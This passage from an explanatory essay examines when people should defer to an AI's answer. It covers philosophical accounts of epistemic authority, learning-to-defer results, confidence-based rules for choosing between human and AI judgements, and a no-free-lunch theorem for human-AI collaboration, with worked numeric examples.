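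The tenant should ask who she would have expected beforehand to be right about a lease if she were 95% sure, the chatbot were 99% sure, and they disagreed. She can't count her own reading of the clause as evidence that the chatbot misread it. She can count her feeling of certainty, but only to the extent that such feelings have been reliable in the past.

The rule lets people who are wrong about a whole subject dismiss advisors who are right about it. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about it because she thinks Beth is wrong about the related questions. Elga accepts this result, but by the same reasoning a person with many false beliefs about nutrition could lower their rating of an AI for every correct answer it gave on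 the subject, and then feel entitled to ignore the next one. Elga offers no general method for rating an advisor's competence, so the rule depends on how accurate the person's own estimate is.

### The argument for deferring

With these pieces in place, the case for using an AI's answer takes three steps:

1. The AI is right more often than I am on this class of question.
2. I know nothing about this case that would change that comparison.
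3. So I should use its answer.

Joseph Raz made a similar argument about political authority, which *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) calls the Track Record Argument. Raz imagines someone who makes up their own mind first and then gives some extra weight to the authority's view. Their error rate falls to the authority's in cases where the extra weight changes their mind, but stays at their own higher rate in the rest. If they have no other relevant information, they do best by following the authority every time.

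Linda Zagzebski, who applied Raz's ideas to belief, also pointed to experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so if their choices are unrelated to the sequence, they are right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

The first step depends on how one groups the cases. A chatbot may be right more often than the tenant about leases in general, but less often about leases under an unusual local law. Cases in a narrower class are more like the one at hand, but there are fewer of them to learn from. If an AI was right on 750 of 1,000 past questions, its true accuracy is probably between 72% and 78%. If it was right on 15 of 20, the range is roughly 53% to 89%, which may be too wide to tell who is more accurate. Someone who picks the class after seeing the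 AI's answer can also nearly always find one in which they were right more often than the AI. Elga's restriction helps here too, since it implies that the choice of class should not depend on one's view of the disputed answer.

*Private information or felt certainty?* The landlord's email is a fact about the case that the chatbot lacked, and it can defeat the second step, as can a symptom that a doctor noticed but did not enter into the system. But the tenant's conviction that she has read the lease correctly comes from the same document the chatbot read, and it adds evidence only to the extent that her past convictions proved right. A practical test is whether she can name the fact, check that the AI did not have it, and explain why it would change the answer. Some experts notice things they cannot put into words, and their evidence has to come from a record of being right when they overruled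 the AI.

Lackey objects that one can do better than always following an authority, by making exceptions when one is certain, or knows, that it is wrong, or when what it says is highly doubtful. This is true of someone whose certainty is a good guide, but it helps a miscalibrated person less, because they cannot tell knowing from merely feeling certain. Suppose a person feels certain that an AI is wrong on 100 yes/no questions, overrules it on all of them, and is right on 40. The AI was right on the other 60, so the person would have had 20 more correct answers by following it. A person therefore needs a record of how often they are right when they make exceptions, just as they need one of how often the AI is right.

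*Does it follow that one should use the answer?* Even if both premises are true, they support adopting only the answer, as the treatment example showed. Arnon Keren also objected to Raz's argument on the grounds that one could suspend judgement instead of agreeing or disagreeing, and so at least avoid believing a falsehood. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, replied that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that one should then do the same. This reply works for a well-calibrated authority, but an overconfident AI will suspend judgement too rarely, and so will a person who copies it.

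Other objections concern what a person loses by deferring. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only because a competent colleague told her, without giving reasons. The diagnosis is correct, but Matilda cannot answer the patient's questions or respond to a challenge, and Lackey argues that an expert should not assert something flatly when she knows it only in this way. The same would hold for a doctor who passes on an AI's unexplained verdict. If the doctor had the authority to reject the verdict, she also remains responsible for the result.

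Deferring can also weaken skills. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, warns that specialists who routinely accept an AI's outputs may lose the ability to check them. These problems don't make the AI's answer less likely to be true, but they are reasons to ask for explanations, to say where a diagnosis came from, and to keep practising on some cases without the AI. They can justify overruling a more accurate AI only if the understanding or skill is worth the extra errors.

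### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Zagzebski holds that when a person defers to an authority, the authority's belief should replace the person's own reasons, a view known as preemption. The person need not forget those reasons, but should not weigh them against the authority's view. Lackey recounts Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without also weighing how much of a hurry they are in. Zagzebski thinks that before deferring, the person must judge, as carefully as they can, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working things out alone. She allows that even a GPS device can be an authority in this sense.

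Lackey argues that we should treat experts as advisors and weigh their testimony with our other evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses. On her view, preemption leaves a believer defenceless against a bad authority. Someone whose pastor is their authority on morals, and who is told by him that women are morally inferior to men, would have to set aside all the evidence against that claim. Zagzebski argues that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey responds that the prescription looks absurd only in light of the patient's other beliefs, so the patient must be weighing evidence after all. She adds that preemption gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, and that a person who later loses faith in their authority may find that they have gathered no evidence of their own.

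She also points out that the Track Record Argument doesn't require replacement. Someone who always gives the authority's view more weight than their own reasons will have the same record as someone who discards those reasons. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of the authority view against her criticisms.

For a person with access to records, the disagreement is partly a factual question about whether their own reasons add any information once they know the AI's answer. Suppose that the answers the AI gives with 99% confidence are right 90% of the time overall, but 96% of the time when a doctor has independently reached the same diagnosis and 72% when she has reached the other one. (The average is 90% if she agrees in three quarters of cases.) Her opinion then adds information. When they disagree, she should still accept the AI's diagnosis, since it is right 72% of the time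 and hers only 28%. But she should give the dangerous treatment only when they agree, because only then is the probability that the diagnosis is right above 95%. If the AI were right 90% of the time whether or not she agreed, her opinion would add no information, and she could replace it with the AI's without any loss.

Lange applies the debate to AI. He argues that some systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users, but rejects preemption for them. Users may wrongly assume that such a system has already considered everything they know, and often cannot reconstruct its reasoning. He proposes that a user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

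- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a way of adding the AI's output to one's own reasons. In practice it works more like a switch, because it has no rule for how much weight to give each side when one of the four situations arises. It also has no separate test for confidence. An AI that usually picks the right diagnosis but is 9 points overconfident might pass all four tests, unless the user counts overconfidence as a recurring error. Lange also writes that AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt. Chatbots now do express doubt, but in the measurements in the previous section, that doubt ranged from informative to useless.

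Few current systems qualify as authorities by Lange's standards, though carefully validated medical imaging tools come close. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that high predictive accuracy can give an AI genuine expertise or oblige people to rely on it. A person can accept this and still use the AI's answer, because the three-step argument requires only that the AI be right more often. Whether the AI is an expert matters more for duty and blame.

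### Judging who is better calibrated

All of these accounts require the person to judge how reliable the AI is, how reliable they are themselves, and whether this case is an exception. If their confidence is a poor guide to the truth about leases or diseases, it may be just as poor a guide to who is more reliable. If they ask a second advisor to settle the matter, they must judge that advisor's reliability too.

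Introspection cannot stop this regress. Zagzebski accepts that people cannot prove without circular reasoning that their own faculties are reliable, and concludes that some basic trust in oneself is unavoidable. But trusting one's eyes and memory does not settle whether one is better than a chatbot at reading leases. Comparing answers with the chatbot doesn't settle it either without an independent way to learn which answers are right, just as Elga's horse-racing friends needed someone to tell them which horses had won.

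Records supply that missing information. If someone writes down each party's answer and confidence before the outcome is known, and later checks the answers against it, comparing the parties is largely a matter of counting. A person who is badly miscalibrated about medical diagnoses can still count how many of 200 past diagnoses were right. It helps if someone else keeps the record, because people may forget their own misses or decide afterwards that a vague answer was correct.

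This reply replaces a hard judgement with easier ones. The person must still trust whoever kept the record and decide which past cases resemble the present one. They must also check that the record comes from the version of the AI they are using, since it may no longer apply after the model changes. The recorded outcomes can be misleading too. If a hospital takes biopsies only from patients whom the AI or the doctor flagged, the record will omit the cancers that both missed. If the "correct" answers are experts' opinions, the record measures agreement with those experts rather than accuracy.

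Many moral and political questions have no outcome that settles who was right. For these, Lackey suggests judging advisors by other qualities, such as how clearly they explain a subject, how well they answer questions and how open they are to objections. These qualities are reasonable to want in a human consultant, but they are weaker evidence about a chatbot, because developers have trained it to produce answers that people like, and it can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

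## Choosing between two answers when both confidences are wrong

When outcomes show who was right, we can record how often a person or an AI is correct at each level of stated confidence. If both have such records and their answers differ, the natural policy is to use the answer whose stated confidence has the higher recorded accuracy. Under certain conditions, no other policy for choosing between the two answers does better.

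### The rule and why it works

The rule has three steps:

1. Get the person's answer and confidence before they see the AI's.
2. Recalibrate each party's confidence on that party's own record.
3. If the answers differ, use the one with the higher recalibrated confidence.

To see why this works, consider all the cases in which the human states one particular confidence and the AI states another. Suppose the human is right in 65% of them and the AI in 60%. The choice made for this group doesn't affect any other group, so overall accuracy is highest when we use the answers of whichever party is more accurate in each group. Cases where the two agree add equally to both accuracies, so the five-point gap comes entirely from cases where their answers differ.

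This proof uses each party's accuracy given both confidences, while step 2 looks up each party's accuracy given only its own confidence. The step 2 figures are right for the proof only if, at a given confidence, neither party's accuracy depends on the other's confidence. That may not hold if both find the same cases hard.

Machine-learning researchers reached the same rule while studying classifiers that may decline to answer. In 1970 C. K. Chow assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller penalty *c* to declining. If the classifier's best answer is right with probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so it should decline whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with *c* = 0.2, where the classifier should answer whenever *p* is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining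 Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if one knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. But precision matters only near the threshold, so a rough record is enough when the human's and the AI's accuracies are far apart.

Now suppose that declining means passing the case to a person. The cost *c* becomes the person's chance of error, so a *c* of 0.2 stands for someone who is right 80% of the time, and *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) accordingly treats Chow's rule as a special case of deferral. People are better at some cases than others, however. Mozannar and Sontag therefore let the person's accuracy vary in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their condition is to pass case *x* to the human when

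P(human is right, given *x*) > P(AI is right, given *x*).

This condition is "Bayes-optimal", meaning that no other way of assigning cases using the same information makes fewer errors on average. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) proves that, with several experts, the best policy is to follow whoever is most likely to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the condition to an expert whose reliability changes over time, using the expert's current accuracy in the comparison. If a doctor has changed specialty, for example, relying on their earlier record may lead to deferring to the wrong party.

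Grouping cases by confidence alone can also hide where the human is better than the AI. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a calibrated chooser chooses optimally only if its grouping separates the cases where the human is better from those where the AI is. If the tenant reads handwritten amendments better than the chatbot does, she won't be able to see that in a record sorted only by confidence.

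### The rule in the running example

For the running example, assume that each party's accuracy at a given confidence does not depend on the other's confidence, and that the two confidence levels occur independently. The 1,000 cases then fall into four groups:

| Human says | AI says | Cases | Human right | AI right | Higher stated confidence | Higher recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
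| 95% | 99% | 200 | 80% | 90% | AI | AI |
| 95% | 90% | 200 | 80% | 60% | Human | Human |
| 70% | 99% | 300 | 65% | 90% | AI | AI |
| 70% | 90% | 300 | 65% | 60% | AI | Human |

Following the higher stated confidence gives 180 + 160 + 270 + 180 = 790 right answers, or 79%. Following the higher recalibrated confidence gives 180 + 160 + 270 + 195 = 805, or 80.5%. The AI alone scores 75% and the human alone 71%. Most of the improvement over the AI needs no recalibration, because the more accurate party has the higher stated confidence in three of the four groups, even though the stated confidences are inflated. Recalibration adds 15 right answers, all from the group where the human's stated confidence is 70% and the AI's is 90%.

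The AI wins that group on stated confidence because its "90%" is 30 points too high, while the human's "70%" is only 5 points too high. Equal inflation would have left the more accurate party with the higher stated confidence. For example, adding 10 points to accuracies of 80% and 70% gives stated confidences of 90% and 80%. Any distortion that both parties share preserves the order, as long as higher accuracy always leads to higher stated confidence. That condition can fail at the top of the scale. Because confidence is capped at 100%, 15 points of inflation would turn accuracies of 87% and 95% both into 100%.

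Even when a human and an AI are equally overconfident on average, the more confident answer can be less likely to be right. Suppose a human says "90%" half the time and "70%" the other half, and is right 70% of the time in both cases. An AI always says "85%" and is right 75% of the time. Both are overconfident by 10 points on average, but someone who followed the higher stated confidence would wrongly prefer the human's "90%" answers to the AI's.

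### Unequal costs and the price of a human answer

In medicine, some errors are much worse than others, so the answer more likely to be right is not always the better one to follow. Suppose a doctor thinks a lump is harmless and an AI recommends a biopsy. In past disagreements of this kind, the doctor was right 80% of the time. A missed cancer does 20 units of harm and a needless biopsy does 1. Following the doctor therefore leads to 0.2 × 20 = 4 units of harm on average, and following the AI leads to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The doctor should order the biopsy even though the AI is probably wrong, and should do so whenever the AI's chance of being right is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

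The general rule is to multiply each answer's chance of being wrong by the harm that error would do, and use the answer with the lower product. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that Chow's rule generalizes in the same way, with expected loss replacing the chance of error.

Overconfidence can reverse such a decision, as with the dangerous treatment in the previous section. If the doctor is 97% sure that the lump is harmless and trusts that figure, she would expect 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 units of harm from following her own view and 0.97 from the biopsy, so she would skip the biopsy.

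The decision to consult a human should also account for the human's time. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies systems that try one model first and call a second only when needed. The best policy is to call the second model when the expected fall in the error rate outweighs the resources the call uses. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to experts and other kinds of loss.

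In the running example, the AI's "99%" answers are right 90% of the time. The human never does better than 80%, so there is no reason to ask the human about these. In the 500 cases where the AI's stated confidence is 90%, the AI is right 60% of the time and the human is right 71% of the time on average. Asking the human only about those cases gives 450 + 355 = 805 right answers, the same 80.5% as before, with half the human work.

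Each of those consultations raises the chance of a right answer by 11 percentage points. If a wrong answer costs $100, a consultation is worth $11, and if the human's time costs more than that, the AI should answer everything. Someone who believed the AI's stated 90% confidence would never ask the human, because the human is right only 71% of the time.

### Following the more confident person

People often have no records and go with whoever is more confident. Experiments with pairs of people show when this works.

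Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, had pairs watch two brief displays and say which one contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. If their answers differed, the partners talked until they agreed. The researchers measured sensitivity by how sharply answers changed with the size of the contrast difference. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the partners' sensitivities, the model that best matched the results predicts a joint sensitivity of

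(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

Partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 reach 1.27 together, which is better than either alone. If the weaker partner's sensitivity is only 0.3, they reach 0.92, and the stronger partner would do better alone. The break-even point is where the ratio of the weaker partner's sensitivity to the stronger's is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. To test this, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display in some trials. Pairs then did no better on average than their better member, and most of those with a ratio below 0.4 did worse.

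In this model, confidence reflects the strength of a person's impression relative to their own visual noise. At the same confidence, a poor observer is therefore right less often than a good one, and recalibration would correct for this. In two further experiments, pairs who could share only their answers did not benefit, even though they learned after each trial who had been right. Pairs who could talk benefited without ever learning the right answers.

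*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that pairs can outperform their better member without talking. In the study, 38 people did the same task alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then matched people of similar ability into 19 pairs and took the more confident answer each time. These answers were correct 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%.

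Choosing the more confident answer fails on questions that mislead most people. Koriat tested pairs of participants on lines and shapes that most people misjudged. The better participant in each pair was right 26.6% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the more confident answer and 31.9% for the less confident one. He argues that people are more confident in answers that are widely shared, and that widely shared answers are usually right. But if two people disagree over whether Canberra or Sydney is Australia's capital, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

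Recalibration cannot fix this unless we can identify the misleading questions in advance. Experts have the same problem. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, some experts gave opposite diagnoses when they judged the same case twice. Taking the more confident of the two diagnoses improved accuracy on "kind" cases and reduced it on "wicked" ones.

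Confidence may also predict accuracy in a test but not at work. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* found that family doctors' confidence rose with their accuracy on written cases, but not when they examined actors playing patients.

*Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) compared Koriat's method of taking the more confident answer with the decisions of 29 real pairs. The method beat the better partner only if the weaker partner's sensitivity was at least about 60% of the stronger partner's. Real pairs did as well as the method when the partners had similar sensitivity and better when they did not. They sided more often with the partner whose confidence had the higher AUROC, so they seem to have noticed whose confidence was worth following.

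Koriat had first rescaled the confidences so that everyone had the same average and spread. Unlike recalibration, this needs no record of right and wrong answers. But Bang and colleagues found that it helped similar partners slightly and hurt dissimilar ones, whose confidence may differ because their ability does. In the running example, rescaling would correct the group where the human says 70% and the AI 90%, but also rank the human's "95%" above the AI's "99%". The result is 78.5%, slightly worse than using the raw figures.

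### Confidence that moves toward the partner's

A track record is useful only if the same stated confidence keeps meaning the same thing. People who work together tend to converge on similar confidence levels, which psychologists call confidence matching. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, studied why, using computer-generated partners who were systematically under- or overconfident. When participants got no feedback, their partner's confidence affected how often they looked for more information, which suggests that it changed how sure they felt. When participants got feedback and the more confident answer always counted as the joint decision, they again matched their partner's stated confidence, but their search for information did not change.

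Participants in that second condition had a reason to adjust their stated confidence, since an overconfident partner would otherwise decide every answer. People have the same incentive in a workplace that always uses the more confident of a human's and an AI's answers. Recalibration reduces this incentive because it eventually discounts inflated confidence, but the record of past answers takes time to reflect a change in how someone reports confidence.

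Confidence matching can be useful when partners have similar ability and no track records, since it puts their confidence on a common scale. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues tested 105 pairs on general knowledge in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026). Matching predicted gains in accuracy only when partners saw each other's answers and confidence ratings without talking. Discussion produced larger gains, but matching did not explain them.

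People also match their confidence to an AI's. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted other people's incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again, with 40 cases in each stage. Their confidence moved toward the AI's and stayed there after they stopped using it. Feedback on each answer weakened the effect. Asking for the human's confidence before showing the AI's therefore doesn't fully prevent the effect, because earlier cases may already have shifted the human's confidence. The human's record needs updating after they start to work with an AI.

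### Choosing an AI partner

Under this rule, a less accurate AI can be a better partner than a more accurate one. An AI that is right on 396 of the 400 cases where it is most confident and on 300 of the other 600 has an accuracy of 69.6%, lower than the 75% of the AI in the running example. But if the human from that example answers the 600 cases where the AI is less confident and is right on 71% of them, the pair is right on 396 + 426 = 822 of the 1,000 cases, or 82.2%.

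Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who had to say which of four colors was most common in a moving field of dots. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. Each then saw answers and confidence ratings from one of five simulated AIs and could revise their answer.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
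| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than the three AIs that were right 66% of the time but had lower AUROCs. Participants learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could find out how well the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right. *Learning to Trust* (2026) confirms that people can mentally recalibrate an AI's confidence this way. Few chatbot users get such regular feedback, and an AUROC of 0.99 is far above what real models usually reach.

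*The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* found that, on an image-classification dataset, better discrimination by either the human or the AI can improve their joint decisions.

Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, applied Koriat's method to a human and a simulated AI. Participants steered two simulated robots and judged which responded with less delay. The AI was right 70% of the time, and the researchers drew its confidence from the ratings of earlier participants. One version used people with an AUROC of at least 0.65 and the other people with 0.55 or less. (The paper calls this "calibration", but it is discrimination.)

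Among the 80 participants analysed, following the more confident party settled disagreements more accurately than letting the participant decide after seeing the AI's answer. This method scored 75.0% with the more discriminating AI and 70.5% with the less discriminating one, where it was no better than relying on the more accurate party alone. The task favoured the method by adjusting its difficulty to keep participants close to 70% accuracy, the same as the AI. Because the AI's confidence came from people, the results may not apply to a language model that reports 90% confidence for almost every answer.

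Quiz teams that worked with real AI systems in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) had less success choosing by confidence. The analysis covered cases where a team revised its answer, the candidate answers conflicted and at least one was correct. Excluding cases where the team adopted an answer that both its AI systems shared, teams were right 54.5% of the time when they chose by the AI's confidence, 50.0% when they seemed to choose at random, and 83.3% when they relied on the AI's explanation. The 54.5% is a rough figure because teams chose by confidence in only 3.6% of these cases.

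### How many past cases the rule needs

Small differences in accuracy take a lot of data to detect. Suppose that a human and an AI have true accuracies of 71% and 75%, and that each answers *n* separate cases. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29/*n* + 0.75 × 0.25/*n*).

This margin equals 4 points when *n* is about 945, so telling the two apart takes roughly 1,000 cases for each party. Even then, the observed gap will fall below the margin by chance about half the time. Detecting the difference in 80% of attempts takes about 1,930 cases each.

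Comparing accuracies at particular confidence levels is harder because each level has fewer cases. In the running example, the human is right on 65% of 600 answers given at "70%" confidence, and the AI is right on 60% of 500 answers given at "90%". The margin of error on that 5-point difference is 5.7 points, so even with this many answers, there is some doubt about whether the human is more accurate at these levels. The comparison between the AI's "99%" answers and the human's "95%" answers is more reliable, because the gap is 10 points and the margin is 4.7.

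Most people will have far fewer cases. With 50 each, the margin is about 17 points, so they can identify a much better party but not a slightly better one. Choosing the wrong party matters least when the two are close. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* proves that the penalty is proportional to the difference in their chances of error. Someone who wrongly prefers the 71% human to the 75% AI loses 4 right answers in every 100. But a short record may also hide a large difference, which would make the wrong choice more harmful.

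Estimates from a short record are more reliable with only two or three levels of confidence, such as "sure" and "unsure". Moving each level's estimated accuracy toward the party's overall accuracy also helps. For example, an AI that is right 75% of the time overall might have got all ten of its "99%" answers right. Ten answers are too few to justify expecting 100%. Adding 20 imaginary answers, 75% of them right, gives an estimate of (10 + 15)/30, or 83%. The number of imaginary answers is a judgement about how much accuracy usually varies between levels, and it matters less as real answers accumulate.

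Without a record of who is better, using both judgements is usually safer than relying on one party. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooled readings of spine images beat the average reader. They also beat the group's best reader when the readers were similar in skill, but did worse than that reader when skill differed too much. Once a record shows a large difference, the better party should decide.

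To choose between two answers, only the cases where the human and the AI disagree need checking, which helps because checking outcomes is often the most laborious part of keeping a record. If the AI is right in 28 of 40 yes/no disagreements, it is very probably more accurate than the human on such cases, since if they were equally accurate, the AI would be right that often less than 1% of the time.

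## Why two separate track records are not enough

In the running example, following the higher recalibrated confidence gave the right answer 80.5% of the time. That result assumed that each party's accuracy at a given confidence does not depend on the other party's confidence. The assumption fails when people and AI systems find the same cases hard. The rule can then do worse than the AI alone, even if both track records are perfectly accurate.

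### The example with shared hard cases

Suppose the two records from the running example and the sizes of the four groups stay the same. The only change is that the human now does much better on the cases where the AI is more confident.

| Human says | AI says | Cases | Human right | AI right | Higher stated confidence | Higher recalibrated confidence | More accurate party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
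| 95% | 99% | 200 | 190 | 180 | AI | AI | Human |
| 70% | 99% | 300 | 240 | 270 | AI | AI | AI |
| 95% | 90% | 200 | 130 | 120 | Human | Human | Human |
| 70% | 90% | 300 | 150 | 180 | AI | Human | AI |

The separate records cannot reveal the change. The human's "95%" answers, for example, are still right in 190 + 130 = 320 of 400 cases. But the policies now rank differently:

- Following the higher recalibrated confidence gives 180 + 270 + 130 + 150 = 730 right answers, or 73%.
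- The AI alone gives 75%.
- Following the higher stated confidence gives 180 + 270 + 130 + 180 = 760, or 76%.
- Following the more accurate party in each group gives 190 + 270 + 130 + 180 = 770, or 77%.

Most of the damage comes from the 300 cases where both parties are less confident. The human's "70%" answers are right 65% of the time on average, but this combines 80% accuracy when the AI is more confident with 50% when it is less confident. The rule compares the 65% average with the AI's 60% and selects the human, who is right only half the time here. This loses 30 right answers. Another 10 are lost where both are more confident, because the rule uses the human's average of 80% when the human's accuracy in those cases is 95%.

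Using stated confidence does better here only by luck. The AI's "90%" is 30 points too high, and that error stops the rule from choosing the human in the group where the human is weakest.

Someone who has only the two separate records cannot know whether recalibration will yield 80.5% or 73%. To find out, they need a joint record, which lists both parties' answers and confidences for the same cases.

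### A no-free-lunch theorem

Perfect calibration would not solve this problem. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers yes/no questions on which two or more parties each state a calibrated probability of "yes". A rule turns these probabilities into a single answer, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. It might follow the most confident party, take a majority vote, or average the probabilities and round the result.

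They proved that any such rule, unless it essentially always follows the same party, will be less accurate than the *worst* party on some set of cases where every party is calibrated.

A small example shows how the proof works for the rule of following the more confident party. Take 160 cases of three kinds:

| Cases | True answer | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 75% sure of "no" | 80% sure of "yes" |
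| 10 | Yes | 75% sure of "no" | Certain of "yes" |
| 120 | Yes | Certain of "yes" | 80% sure of "yes" |

The human cannot tell the first kind of case from the second, and the AI cannot tell the first from the third. Both are calibrated. The human is 75% sure of "no" in the 40 cases of the first and second kinds, and is right in 30. The AI is 80% sure of "yes" in the 150 cases of the first and third kinds, and is right in 120. The rule follows the AI in the 30 cases of the first kind and is wrong, but it is right in the rest. So it makes 30 errors, as many as the AI, while the human makes only 10.

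If we add another 160 cases with the roles of human and AI swapped, each party makes 40 errors over all 320 cases and is right 87.5% of the time. The rule makes 60 errors and is right about 81% of the time.

The general proof uses the same construction. If a rule doesn't always follow the same party, then it overrules each party at some combination of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build a set of cases around each of these combinations. Each set has one group of cases where the rule's answer is wrong and, for each party, another group that this party alone cannot distinguish from the first. They choose the group sizes so that every party is calibrated. On each set, the rule does worse than the party it overrules and no better than the others. Combining the sets in equal parts therefore gives a set on which the rule does worse than every party.

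The condition is so strict that a rule loses the guarantee even if it lets the human's opinion decide only when the AI states exactly 50% and follows the AI otherwise.

The theorem has one exception, which is when a calibrated party is certain. A calibrated party that states 0% or 100% is always right, so following it is safe whatever the others believe. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party normally decide, with the other stepping in only to correct obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a party that is right in 95% of such cases overall may be right much less often when the other party disagrees.

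This exception is little help to miscalibrated parties. The trivia experiments showed that people who say they are 100% sure are often wrong. Recalibration would lower their figure to something like 80%, so the exception would no longer apply. It may still nearly hold for some obvious errors, such as an AI report that describes the wrong patient's scan.

### Independence or joint data

Many methods do combine several opinions successfully, and Peng and colleagues attribute their success to two conditions that the theorem leaves out. One is independence. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) assumes that each juror is more likely than not to be right and that the jurors' errors are independent. If three such jurors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. The first version of the running example also relied on independence.

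The other condition is data on how the parties behave together. A program that learns from past cases which expert to trust, and when, uses such a joint record, as do the routers that researchers train through "learning to defer". Peng and colleagues recommend collecting joint data because nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI err independently.

### How much a worst case matters

The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. In the 320-case example, the parties are uncertain together only where the more confident one is wrong, which would be a strange coincidence in practice. A rule that fails there might still help in most hospitals or offices. The theorem matters most to someone who wants a guarantee before they have any joint data, because it rules out such a guarantee.

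It also covers only the number of right answers, and only yes/no questions. Peng and colleagues point out that averaging the probabilities is safe if the goal is a good squared-error score, such as the Brier score. For any outcome *y*, the squared error of the average of two probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ is at most the average of their squared errors:

((*q*₁ + *q*₂)/2 − *y*)² ≤ ½(*q*₁ − *y*)² + ½(*q*₂ − *y*)².

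The average therefore cannot score worse than the worse of the two parties. In the 320 cases above, each party has a Brier score of 0.098, and the averaged probability has a better score of 0.068. But rounding that average to "yes" or "no" gives 60 errors, compared with 40 for each party. Whether averaging helps in these cases depends on whether the user needs a probability or a decision.

A more realistic kind of uncertainty leads to a similar difficulty. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a person who knows how good their own estimates are and how the AI's estimates relate to them, but not how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. Scientists are often in this position, because they can ask a language model to forecast hundreds of experiments and compare its forecasts with their own, but can run only a few of the experiments.

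Byun and Wilder asked when such a person can use the AI and be sure of doing at least as well as they would alone, whatever the AI's true quality within the range they consider possible. (This is a guarantee of augmentation, not of complementarity.) In their basic model, errors follow a normal distribution and the aim is a low squared error. Let δ be the weakest link between the AI's estimates and the truth that the person considers possible, measured as a covariance. Let γ be the highest possible covariance between the two parties' errors, and *v* the share of the variation in the human's estimates that is noise. A rule that guarantees an improvement exists if

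γ < δ × *v*.

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition holds whenever the AI has some minimum link to the truth. Positive correlation makes the condition harder to meet, especially for a good judge. With δ = 0.5, a person whose estimates are 40% noise can tolerate an error covariance of up to 0.2, but the limit falls to 0.05 for someone whose estimates are 10% noise. A person who knew the AI's true quality would face no such limit and could benefit from any new information in its estimates.

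Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social-science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. So the shared hard cases in the running example are more realistic than the independent ones, although the example's exact figures are invented.

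### When calibrated confidence points the wrong way

A joint record can also reveal cases where an AI's higher confidence should make a person *less* inclined to act. Confidence here means the probability the AI gives to a particular outcome, such as rain. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this can happen even with a perfectly calibrated AI.

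Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether a patient has a certain disease. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 30%. The AI works from a scan, on which an old scar can look like the disease. The doctor knows which patients have scars. The table shows how many patients have the disease in each group of 100.

| Doctor's own estimate | AI states 40% | AI states 60% |
|---|---|---|
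| Low | 35 | 25 |
| High | 45 | 95 |

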